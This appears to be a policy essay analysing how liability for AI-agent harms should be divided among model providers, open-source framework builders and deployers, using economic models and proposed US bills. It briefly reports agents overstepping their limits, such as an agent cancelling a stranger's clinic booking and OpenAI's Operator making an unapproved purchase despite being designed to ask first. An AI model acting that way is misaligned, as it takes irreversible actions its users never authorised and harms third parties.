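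*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the federal government collect reports of AI incidents in a database modelled on one for aviation. Better data would help insurers price coverage for the firm that sells a booking assistant. It would help an unpaid framework builder less, because they have no revenue to pay the premium with.

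## How each division changes the incentive to build safeguards

A rule that would leave Anthropic with a $700,000 loss after an injury also gives it a reason to prevent the injury. Economists who study accident law judge liability rules mainly by that effect. On this view, a good division of liability leads somebody to build the safeguards worth having, even if it looks unfair to the party that pays.

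### The least-cost avoider

In his foundational 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi starts from the idea that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents, avoiding them and running the legal system (Posner, 2005). By that standard, a safeguard is not worth building if it costs more than the harm it prevents. Calabresi would put the responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost.

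It can be hard to tell who the least-cost avoider is. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best what they will do with an AI system but may not know the weaknesses that its developers found, so nobody in the chain has all the information. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) propose that if a court can't identify the least-cost avoider, it should put the cost on whoever can most cheaply persuade that party to act.

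The division of liability matters because bargaining takes time and money. If it took neither, the parties would pay each other for every worthwhile precaution, whoever was liable at the start. Anthropic, for example, would pay framework builders to add approval prompts. In practice, it would have to find and negotiate with each of them, including everyone who has copied and changed OpenClaw's code.

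### A worked example

Suppose one framework's users have a 10% chance of causing a single serious injury in a year, and the injury costs $1,000,000, the same as the award in the earlier example. The provider can monitor requests for $30,000, and the framework builder can add an approval prompt for $10,000. Each safeguard halves whatever chance of injury remains.

| Safeguards | Their cost | Chance of injury | Expected harm | Total cost |
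|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Monitoring only | 30 | 5% | 50 | 80 |
| Approval prompt only | 10 | 5% | 50 | 60 |
| Both | 40 | 2.5% | 25 | 65 |

These figures are invented, but it is realistic to assume that a prompt will sometimes fail. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases.

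The prompt alone gives the lowest total, because adding monitoring would cost 30 and prevent only another 25 of expected harm. The builder is therefore the least-cost avoider.

Now let the builder bear a share *s* of the harm and the provider the rest, and assume that each minimises its own costs. The builder adds the prompt if his share of the harm it prevents is more than 10:

- if the provider doesn't monitor, 50*s* > 10, so *s* must be above 20%;
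- if the provider monitors, 25*s* > 10, so *s* must be above 40%.

Monitoring costs the provider 30. If there is no prompt, the provider monitors when 50(1 − *s*) > 30, that is, when *s* is below 40%. If there is a prompt, monitoring saves the provider at most 25, so it never monitors.

An outcome is stable when neither party would gain by changing its own decision. If the builder bears more than 40% of the liability, the only stable outcome is that the builder adds the prompt and the provider does not monitor, at a total cost of 60. If the builder bears less than 20%, the only stable outcome is that the provider monitors and the builder adds no prompt, at a total cost of 80. Between 20% and 40%, both outcomes are stable, because once one party has its safeguard in place, the other would gain too little from adding its own. The same legal rule can then lead to a total cost of 60 or 80, depending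 on who acted first.

If monitoring costs only 5, building both safeguards becomes the best option. Together they cost 15 and leave 25 of expected harm, for a total of 40. The parties build both when the builder's share is between 40% and 80%. Below that range the builder leaves prevention to the provider, and above it the provider leaves it to the builder.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that if several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that spares any of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in safeguards. That is right when monitoring costs 5, but when it costs 30, sparing the provider does no damage because monitoring isn't worth having once the prompt exists. To choose the best share, a court or legislature would need to know the cost of monitoring, and the provider is the party most likely to know it.

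### Sharing a loss within a team

An equal split gives the best result in both versions of the example, partly because the example treats each safeguard as all or nothing. A real prompt can be better or worse. Suppose the builder could spend another 6 to make the prompt show whose booking is at stake, and prevent another 10 of expected harm. The improvement is worth making, but a builder who bears half the harm saves only 5, so he leaves it out.

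The economist Bengt Holmström analyzed a general version of this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Each member of a team chooses how much effort to make, and only the team's total output can be observed. The members then divide that output among themselves. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the whole output leads every member to make the efficient effort. Border (2004) works through the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*.

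The reason is easiest to see when each member's pay changes smoothly with the team's output. A member makes the efficient effort only if he bears the full effect of his own slacking, so his pay must fall by one dollar whenever output falls by one dollar. Every member needs that incentive, but if the members share exactly what the team produces, their losses from a one-dollar fall can add up to only one dollar. Two parties to an accident are in the same position, because each would have to bear 100% of the harm to take efficient care, but their shares can add up to only 100%.

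Holmström's solution is to drop the requirement that the shares add up to the total. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise, so a shortfall costs the team much more than the missing output. In accident law, the equivalent is for each party to pay the full 1,000, with one payment going to the victim and the other perhaps to the state. In the agent example, the parties would then build only the prompt when monitoring costs 30 and both safeguards when it costs 5, without anyone having to choose a share. But together they would pay twice the loss from each injury, which might drive useful agents off the market.

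Even in theory, the solution doesn't always work when the members dislike risk, as Rasmusen (1987) notes in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. Ordinary tort law doesn't use it. Even under joint liability, contribution claims bring the defendants' total payments back to the size of the victim's loss.

### When the builder cannot pay

Making the builder solely liable makes sense if he is the least-cost avoider, but only if he has enough assets to cover the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a party treats liability beyond its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 in assets reacts to a possible $100,000 judgment as he would to a $30,000 one.

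Suppose the builder has assets of 100. Without the prompt, he has a 10% chance of losing them, an expected loss of 10. With it, he pays 10 for the prompt and still has a 5% chance of losing everything, for an expected loss of 15, so he skips the prompt. The total cost returns to 100, the worst figure in the table, and a victim can collect only a tenth of her loss.

He is also unlikely to buy insurance. If the man in Shavell's example, who has $30,000, bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne himself.

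Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, and the same is true in the example. Under strict liability, the prompt only makes the builder's loss less likely, so he needs assets of more than 200 before it is worth adding. Under negligence, if adding the prompt frees him from liability altogether, assets of just over 100 are enough. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports the opposite ranking when precautions require money rather than effort. An injurer who spends money on a precaution can no longer lose that money in court. For this builder, that lowers the strict liability threshold only from 200 to 190.

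A government could require the builder to insure. A fair premium for full cover would be 100 without the prompt and 50 with it, so the builder would add the prompt. This works only if the insurer checks for the prompt. If the insurer charged everyone the same, then in Shavell's model full cover would leave the builder with no reason to take care. Open-source code makes the check easy, since anyone can read the default settings.

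A volunteer with no revenue won't pay an insurance premium of 50 a year to give software away. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep people with few assets out of an activity even when it would be desirable for them to take part.

### Making the prompt a condition of access

Another remedy on Shavell's 1986 list is to extend liability to a party that has money and can control the injurer. A hosted provider has the money, and has some control over the builder because the framework is useless without a model. The next table keeps the builder's assets at 100 and the cost of monitoring at 30.

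| Liability rule | What the parties build | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Builder alone liable | Nothing | 100 |
| Equal shares, several liability | Nothing | 100 |
| Equal shares, joint and several liability | Monitoring | 80 |
| Provider alone liable | Monitoring | 80 |
| Provider alone liable, and able to require the prompt | Approval prompt | 60 |

Under several liability, the provider bears 500 of any loss, so monitoring saves it 25, which is less than the 30 that monitoring costs. Under joint liability, the provider pays the victim 1,000 and recovers only 100 from the builder. Monitoring then saves it 45, so the provider has reason to pay for it and does.

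The last row depends on the provider's power to refuse service. The provider tells framework builders that its models will work only with software that asks before irreversible actions. With the prompt in place, the provider faces an expected loss of 50, compared with 80 if it monitors instead. It could reimburse the builder's cost of 10 and still lose less than by monitoring. This is an example of Calabresi and Melamed's fallback, because the builder is the least-cost avoider and the provider can get it to act by publishing one rule for all builders.

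The provider must still check whether builders comply. The prompt runs on the deployer's machine, and a modified framework could report an approval that nobody gave or identify itself as a different program. The provider could test each release of the popular frameworks and refuse the rest. But if testing cost more than 30 for this framework, the provider would do better to monitor.

Competition also weakens the condition, since a deployer who finds it annoying can connect OpenClaw to another company's model. The condition is much more effective if every hosted provider faces the same liability, because each then has the same reason to impose it.

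### Users who switch the prompt off

The example has assumed that every deployer leaves the prompt on. If three in ten switch it off, as in the earlier figures on default settings, the prompt prevents 35 of expected harm rather than 50. The total cost is then 75 with the prompt alone, still 80 with monitoring alone, and 72.5 with both. Using both becomes the cheapest choice once more than one deployer in five switches the prompt off.

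No split of the harm gets both safeguards adopted. If the provider monitors, the builder adds the prompt only if he bears more than 57% of the harm, but the provider monitors alongside the prompt only if it bears more than 92%, and those shares add up to more than 100%. This is the team problem again, with all-or-nothing safeguards. A provider that bore the whole loss and could require the prompt would choose both, because monitoring would cost it 30 and save it 32.5.

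Making deployers liable would help only if they knew about the danger and had enough to lose. A provider could require frameworks to keep the confirmation prompt on for cancellations and payments but let users turn it off for everything else, which would also make the prompt less annoying.

If the law excused the builder whenever a user had disabled the prompt, a builder would save money by shipping a prompt so irritating that nearly everyone turned it off. The New York post-hole digger case avoids this problem by letting a jury consider whether people had good reason to remove the guard.

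### What a negligence standard changes

Holmström's result assumes that nobody can observe effort. But a court can often see whether a framework had an approval prompt, and negligence law makes liability depend on that kind of fact. Suppose courts hold that a careful builder includes the prompt and that a careful provider doesn't need to monitor. A solvent builder then bears the entire loss if he leaves the prompt out and none of it if he includes it, so he includes it without anyone having to decide how to split the loss.

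The disadvantage is that anyone an agent injures despite the prompt gets nothing. The remaining 50 of expected harm falls on bystanders, so the people who build and run agents don't take it into account. If the agent is worth 55 a year to its users, they will run it for the 10 that the prompt costs, although its full cost to society is 60. Shavell makes the same point more generally, that careful parties have too little reason to do less of a risky activity.

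Courts also have to set the right standard. If they wrongly required monitoring as well, the provider would spend 30 to avoid 50 of liability, and the total would rise from 60 to 65. If they accepted the common practice of shipping agents without a prompt, nobody would be liable and the total would be 100. On these figures, requiring too much adds 5 to the total, far less than the 40 added by requiring too little.

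Calabresi called negligence law "absurd". Posner replies that Calabresi did so without studying how the system worked, and that later research found fewer accidents where drivers were liable for negligence, partly because liability affected their insurance premiums. Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can likewise push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The comparison with drivers fits Anthropic better than an unpaid builder, who has no insurance premium that could rise.

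### Providers of downloadable weights

A developer that publishes weights can write an approval requirement into the licence, but it has no user accounts to suspend if someone ignores the requirement. The option in the last row of the table on liability rules is therefore unavailable, and so is monitoring.

Liability can still affect what the developer does before release. If better refusal training cost 20 and halved the risk, a liable developer would pay for it, and the total cost, including the remaining expected loss, would be 70. But users can retrain the weights, which makes the training worth less, and the developer would still face an expected loss of at least 50 for every framework as risky as this one. It could avoid that by offering the model only as a hosted service, which would restore its control over frameworks but end the open release.

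A less drastic approach would be to look for other parties who can control how the model is used. Cloud companies that run open models for other people can set conditions, just as Anthropic can. When the weights are on a private computer, only the framework builder and the deployer remain, and they are often the two parties with the least money. Regulating default settings directly, which Shavell also lists as a remedy, has an advantage here because the builder must comply whether or not he could pay damages.

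### Two models of the AI supply chain

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models safety investment by a developer that makes a general AI model and a specialist company that adapts it. The developer first brings the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share.

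Some invented figures in the simplest version of this model show the main result. Suppose revenue is 4β₁, they split it equally, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Their profits are

developer: 2β₁ − β₀²

specialist: 2β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The model provider and the framework builder each add 1, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each earns 3. Their joint profit would be highest if each added 2, but, as in Holmström's team problem, each gets only half of the revenue that its own work brings in.

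If a regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 1.8, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to reach the minimum regardless. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and safety drops from 2 to 1.8. If the regulator instead requires the developer to reach 1.2 and the finished product to reach 2.3, safety rises and both companies earn more than they would with no rule.

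Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, doesn't find this backfiring effect. His model has one provider and several competing companies that use its model, and only those companies bear the cost of accidents. Each wants a certain level of safety, *k*ₘ, and adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied:

*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ)

Here *n* measures the provider's safety investment, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well that investment carries over to the companies' own tasks. When the provider invests more in safety, the companies invest less, but total safety doesn't fall. The provider benefits from investing because companies will pay more for a safer model. It may still invest too little, since bargaining leaves it with only part of the value it creates. In this economic model, minimum standards raise safety, although very strict ones can drive the provider out of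 the market.

Tsoy's main model assumes that the provider isn't liable, but he reports that adding provider liability leads to similar results. This may be because the parties can adjust the access fee to pass the cost along. OpenClaw's builder pays no access fee and shares no revenue with Anthropic, so both models fit a company selling a booking assistant much better than they fit the clinic case. Laufer and colleagues also study regulation rather than liability, but their warning applies to a rule that makes only the downstream party pay, because the provider could rely on that party's care in the same way.

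### Suppliers who left the implant market

The usual objection to provider liability is that suppliers will withdraw, as some did with medical implants. In the 1980s a small Texas company, Vitek, sold jaw implants made with DuPont's Teflon. Many broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant and had told Vitek that it didn't make Teflon for medical use. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars on its defence. In 1993 it announced that it would stop supplying materials for permanent implants, and other suppliers also cut back.

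Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. A company that supplies raw materials or component parts for implants can leave a lawsuit early unless it also made or sold the implant, or its material didn't meet the agreed specifications. A court can bring the supplier back after the trial if the supplier's negligence helped cause the injury and the victim is unlikely to collect in full from the other defendants. Congress acknowledged in the Act's findings that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable, but suppliers had left the market partly because of the cost of defending themselves.

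Like the clinic case, this one involves an insolvent integrator and a wealthy supplier of one part. But implants were a tiny market for DuPont, so it gave up little by leaving, whereas agents are a large part of what Anthropic sells. DuPont also had no cheap way to make Vitek's implants safer once it had delivered the Teflon. A hosted provider handles every request the agent makes, so liability could lead it to monitor those requests or set conditions instead of withdrawing.

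A developer that earns nothing directly from its open weights is much more like DuPont. A hosted provider may be in the same position when it deals with a small framework that brings in few customers. The episode also suggests that the cost of lawsuits can matter as much as how damages are finally divided. A provider that wins every case after five years of litigation might still decide that supplying hobbyists' frameworks isn't worthwhile.

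### Anthropic's April cut-off

A provider can restrict a popular framework, as Anthropic did when it cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw. The Next Web attributes that decision to running costs, so it isn't evidence that fear of liability leads providers to impose such restrictions.

The cut-off was also limited, because people could still connect OpenClaw through an API key and pay for what they used. It affected the price of access more than the safety of the agents. A safety condition would have to cover API customers too. Removing heavy users from a fixed-price plan saved Anthropic money, but turning away API customers would lose it revenue because they pay for every request.

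Safeguards can also appear without any threat of liability. The Next Web reports that the start-up Arcade raised $60 million in June to build software that sits outside an agent and checks each request against what its user is allowed to do. Companies have a reason to buy this software because a rogue agent can damage their own accounts and data. The deployer in the clinic case had much less reason to pay for a check that would mainly have protected someone else's appointment.

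### Open source and the search for faults

Provider liability could also slow open-source development even if nobody sues a volunteer. A cautious provider might approve five well-known frameworks and block all others, so a student with a new design could not try it on a good model. Providers also have a commercial motive to block independent frameworks, which compete with products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and a safety condition would give them an excuse to do so.

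Somebody has to bear the loss, and putting it on the provider takes pressure off volunteers, who could never pay it. A published technical condition would also do less damage than a list of approved names. If one project released a good approval prompt for free, other builders could add it for much less than the 10 in the example. A provider might still favour its own products, which is a good reason to limit any condition to a few irreversible actions that outsiders can test.

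Liability may also discourage companies from looking for faults. If Anthropic tests whether Claude cancels strangers' bookings and finds that it does, the patient's lawyers will ask for the results. Strict liability creates less of this problem than negligence does. A strictly liable provider pays whether or not it knew about the fault, so finding it early can only help reduce what it owes. Under negligence, knowing about the fault makes carelessness easier to prove, so a company might prefer not to know. Courts can counter this by asking what a careful company would have discovered.

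Haykel describes a more generous approach that gives companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. A company with immunity has less to fear from its own test results. But it also no longer expects to pay for the harm it causes, so the audits would have to replace all the pressure that liability had provided, and an injured patient would need compensation from somewhere else.

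Courts could also increase liability for providers and builders that fail to test their agents or keep records. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from the American law on cleaning up contaminated sites, which, in its account, holds each contributor liable for a share unless it proves otherwise. Under a similar rule for agents, a provider could use thorough test records to reduce what it owed, an option it would lose by avoiding testing. The rule would disadvantage OpenClaw's builder, whose short-lived audit ledger omits the commands themselves. Fuller records would help him in court but would also store much more of his users' private information.

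## Statutes that would fix the division in advance

Judges in fifty states, deciding cases like the patient's one at a time, could take many years to settle who pays. A statute could settle the question before anyone is hurt. Several members of Congress and one campaign group have drafted such statutes, but none is law, and the Trump administration thinks existing rules are mostly sufficient. A simple way to compare the drafts is to ask how each would affect Anthropic, OpenClaw's builder and the deployer in the clinic case.

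### The White House's reliance on lawsuits

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, agrees. Both argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, and President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

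This argument has some merit, since a company knows its own product better than a regulator does, but the threat of liability works only on a company that expects to pay. The word "creators" is clear enough when one company builds and runs its own agent. The clinic agent, however, has two creators who barely dealt with each other, and Bessent's principle doesn't divide the damages between them. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that the law hasn't settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, accepts that liability could restrain AI companies but proposes three changes to the law first.

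At the White House on 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ten days later the president's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but it didn't specify the consequences for a company that doesn't. Neither the commitments nor the task force's instructions give the patient a claim she could bring to court.

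### Who counts as a developer under the AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is the most detailed of the federal proposals. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give victims stronger protection.

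The bill avoids the argument over whether software is a product by making every AI system a "covered product". It defines an AI system as any software that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, using machine learning or other "computational methods (whether dynamic or static)". Claude obviously qualifies, and OpenClaw almost certainly does too, since it exists to facilitate actions. The definition is so wide that it might also cover the clinic's booking software, which nobody would normally call AI.

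A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system, for personal or commercial use or for use by someone else. The bill has no exception for volunteers, free software or non-profits. Of all the proposals, this one most clearly covers open-source framework builders, who would count as developers. A hobbyist who would escape strict liability today because he sells nothing would face the same rules as Anthropic.

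The patient could sue a developer for careless design, careless warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or supplying a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Liability on the last ground is strict, so a developer would be liable even if it took all possible care. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so Anthropic couldn't argue that nobody designed Claude to test commands on strangers' bookings.

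The patient would still have to prove a defect, and for a design claim she would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative design. A court would have to decide whether that requirement applies to both strict and careless-design claims, because the rule uses the strict claim's term, "unreasonably dangerous", but cross-refers to the claim for careless design. She wouldn't have to identify an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". She could also ask a jury to infer a defect from an incident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. That inference would help her more if she didn't also have to say whether the defect was in Claude or in OpenClaw.

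The bill leaves out section 5 of the Restatement, the rule that protects suppliers of sound components. The omission would be of limited help to the patient, because Claude would itself be a covered product and she would still have to show that it was defective or that Anthropic was careless. She would gain more from the bill's definition of harm, which includes financial injury. A patient who lost only a day's pay rearranging her appointment could bring a product claim, which the economic loss rule now prevents. The gym member would still struggle to bring one, because losing a free place on a waitlist cost no money.

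Together, these provisions are harsh on volunteers. An unpaid programmer could be strictly liable for strangers' financial losses, a broader liability than Nvidia has today for a commercial product. The European directive would exempt that programmer, both because the work is non-commercial and because the losses are purely financial.

### The deployer's exit, and his way back in

Under the bill, a deployer is someone who uses or operates the system, including for personal use. A deployer is liable as a developer only if they substantially modify the product, or intentionally misuse it contrary to its intended use and so cause the harm. If the developer hasn't specified an intended use, a court infers one from the target market and how the product was distributed. OpenClaw's purpose is to run errands, so a user who asks it to find an earlier appointment is neither modifying nor misusing it.

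A court must then grant a deployer's request to be dismissed from the suit if the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can satisfy any likely judgment. If the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction or insolvent, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed. The deployer can later seek reimbursement from the developer, including legal costs.

That arrangement makes sense for a hospital that buys an agent from a foreign company. The hospital, not the patient, chose the supplier, and the risk that the supplier can't be reached gives hospitals a reason to choose carefully. The arrangement works badly in the clinic case, because the bill refers to "the developer" and this agent has at least two. If a court considers Anthropic, which can pay, the deployer leaves the case. If it considers OpenClaw's penniless builder separately, the deployer could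 become liable for the builder's share. Under the earlier figures, which put 40% of a $1,000,000 loss on the builder, the deployer, a private individual, might owe $400,000 for software he neither wrote nor changed.

The bill also doesn't explain how two developers of different parts should share a loss. When a developer and a deployer are both at fault, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability means that either party can be made to pay for the whole harm, which conflicts with limiting each to a portion, so the sentence could support either reading.

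A careless instruction is neither a modification nor an intentional misuse, so the patient could sue the deployer over it only under state negligence law. The bill seems not to bar that claim, but the deployer would argue that the claim conflicts with a federal rule designed to shield ordinary users from liability.

### Modifications and waivers

Under the bill, a change is a substantial modification only if a deployer made it deliberately, the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it changes the product's purpose, function, design or manner of use. Switching on a built-in mode that approves every action would not qualify, because the builder supplied the mode.

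The rule has its largest effect on downloadable weights. In New York's moulding-machine case, the manufacturer escaped liability even though it knew that its customer would cut a hole in the safety gate. Under the AI LEAD Act, that knowledge would have defeated the defence. Meta released Muse Glimmer under a licence that permits changes, and it can expect some users to retrain the model to refuse less. Meta would therefore have trouble calling the retraining a substantial modification. Even if it succeeded, it would escape strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by the change, which would be hard to show if the model sometimes cancelled strangers' bookings before anyone retrained it.

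The bill also prohibits terms that waive any right, rule out any forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the product causes. Anthropic's arbitration clause and its liability cap of 12 months' fees would both be at risk. It is less clear whether the prohibition covers the customer's indemnity, because a promise to reimburse Anthropic doesn't limit what Anthropic owes the victim. Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes this part as covering contracts with deployers and with consumers.

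The bill would also cover the MIT licence, probably by accident. That licence excludes all liability connected with the software, and the bill forbids developers from even including an unreasonable limit on liability. Anyone who publishes an agent framework under the usual open-source terms might therefore be breaking federal law. A volunteer would argue that a complete disclaimer is reasonable when the software is free. An express exception for open-source licences would be a simple fix.

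The Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. The patient would have four years to sue from when she discovered the harm and its cause.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley's more recent proposal, with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, is narrower and tougher. In Hawley's release of 1 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators "announced" the bill, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to close the gap left by its intent requirements, so that the people behind an AI agent could face criminal and civil liability for its hacking. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

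A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests for the two groups:

- an operator is liable if he knows that his agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking;
- a developer is liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.

The deployer is the operator, who would almost certainly escape liability because he had no idea that his agent would touch another patient's booking. When Hawley previewed the bill, he described the test for users more simply, as reckless deployment. That test might cover someone who had read about the gym incident and then gave a similar agent a similar job without supervision.

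Anthropic is more exposed because it tests its models' hacking skills and would struggle to deny knowing about them. The case would then depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is effectively a negligence standard, but it would give the patient a claim under the hacking law that she lacks today. Anthropic could answer that the agent wasn't hacking because it used an ordinary login and a command the booking system accepted.

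The public descriptions of the bill don't make clear whether OpenClaw's builder counts as a developer. In ordinary English he develops an agent and Anthropic develops a model, so he looks like the main target. But Stanciuc describes the bill as aimed at developers who fail to limit "their models' hacking skills", which suggests companies like Anthropic. The bill carries criminal penalties, so if the builder is a developer, a prosecutor could charge a volunteer who should have known what his software could do and left out a reasonable safeguard. Murphy has spoken of jail for company executives and presumably didn't have hobbyists in mind.

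Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University and one of Hawley's witnesses, wanted to go further. He told the Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers already offer a basis for civil claims, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

### The CLAIM Act

A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would do so. Targeted News Service identifies it as a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

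Of the federal proposals, this one could help the patient most. She would not have to find out what Anthropic tested in February or persuade a jury that a more careful company would have done better. The developer would also be liable for harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions.

Trahan's release describes the draft as holding developers accountable for harms caused by "their agents". An agent that OpenAI builds and sells is clearly OpenAI's, but the agent in the clinic case runs Anthropic's model inside OpenClaw on a private computer, and each company would say the agent was somebody else's. If the phrase means the model's developer, Anthropic pays and the volunteer is safe. If it means whoever built the agent software, the patient has a strict claim against a man with no money and must still prove fault against Anthropic. Trahan could settle this with one sentence in the definitions.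 The draft's focus on developers suggests the deployer would stay under ordinary negligence law.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published two model bills in July 2026. The more dramatic one, summarised in the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as companies that use explosives are for blasting damage. Victims would not have to prove a defect.

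Harm is catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys at least $1 billion of property. The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, the threshold works out at

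10²⁶ / (6 × 3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is about 560 trillion tokens, far more than developers have typically used for a model that size, so the bill probably does not cover Meta's open model.

One injured patient is also far below the threshold, but the bill measures harm per event "or over any 12-month period". At the earlier invented rate of one serious injury per 100,000 booking tasks, a single bad tendency in a popular model would injure 500 people over 50 million tasks. If a court added those injuries together, Anthropic would be strictly liable for all of them. The patient might not learn until months later, when other victims came forward, that she no longer needed to prove a defect. Somebody would also have to count the victims, many of whom would never discover that an agent had cancelled their appointments.

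According to the summary, framework builders would be exempt as integrators or "tooling providers", as would deployers, distributors, universities and end users. The exemption covers only the new liability, so the patient could still sue any of them for negligence. A contract that made one of them indemnify the developer would be void. A developer that published the weights of a covered model would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by versions that others had modified.

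The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), is written for state legislatures and suits the clinic case much better. According to the institute's one-page summary (2026), the developer counts as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party alters it "substantially and unforeseeably". Developers, distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable, each with a share based on its actual contribution to the harm. The patient could therefore collect from Anthropic if Claude was defective, and Anthropic could seek contribution. The builder has a fourth role that the bill doesn't list, since he doesn't develop, distribute or run Claude, so a court would have to guess how the bill applies to him.

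### The proposals applied to the clinic case

| Proposal | Status | Anthropic | OpenClaw's builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 and sent to committee | Liable if Claude is defective or Anthropic was careless | A developer, even if unpaid. The text is clear | Normally dismissed, but may stand in for a developer who can't pay |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking | Perhaps the main target. Unclear | Not liable without knowledge |
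| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Liable despite reasonable care, if the agent counts as its own | Liable on the same terms if the agent is his. Unclear | Left to negligence law, it seems |
| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Published July 2026 | Not liable for a single injury | Exempt. The summary is clear | Exempt |
| Model bill on product liability | Published July 2026 for states to adopt | Manufacturer of Claude | Unclear | Can share liability |

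The sponsors mostly seem to have pictured a company that sells an AI product and a customer who uses it. Only the model bill on catastrophic harm expressly mentions the people who make tools and integrate models.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes another Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, released in March, which would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. In the clinic case, the patient's legal position would probably be close to what it already is under ordinary negligence law.

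### The case against broad developer liability

Opponents of these bills focus on the user's role in causing harm. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which AI developers would not be liable for a third party's misuse of their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability rules that might produce excessive lawsuits. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a related argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models, saying that no developer can predict every use of its model and that developers would become reluctant to share models openly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

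Newsom's objection also applies to the Future of Life Institute's computing threshold, since a small model can cancel an appointment as easily as a large one. Li's objection applies most strongly to the AI LEAD Act. A volunteer can't foresee what thousands of strangers will connect to his framework, and he has no revenue to pay for unforeseen harm. Legal defense costs alone could drive him away, as they did some implant suppliers.

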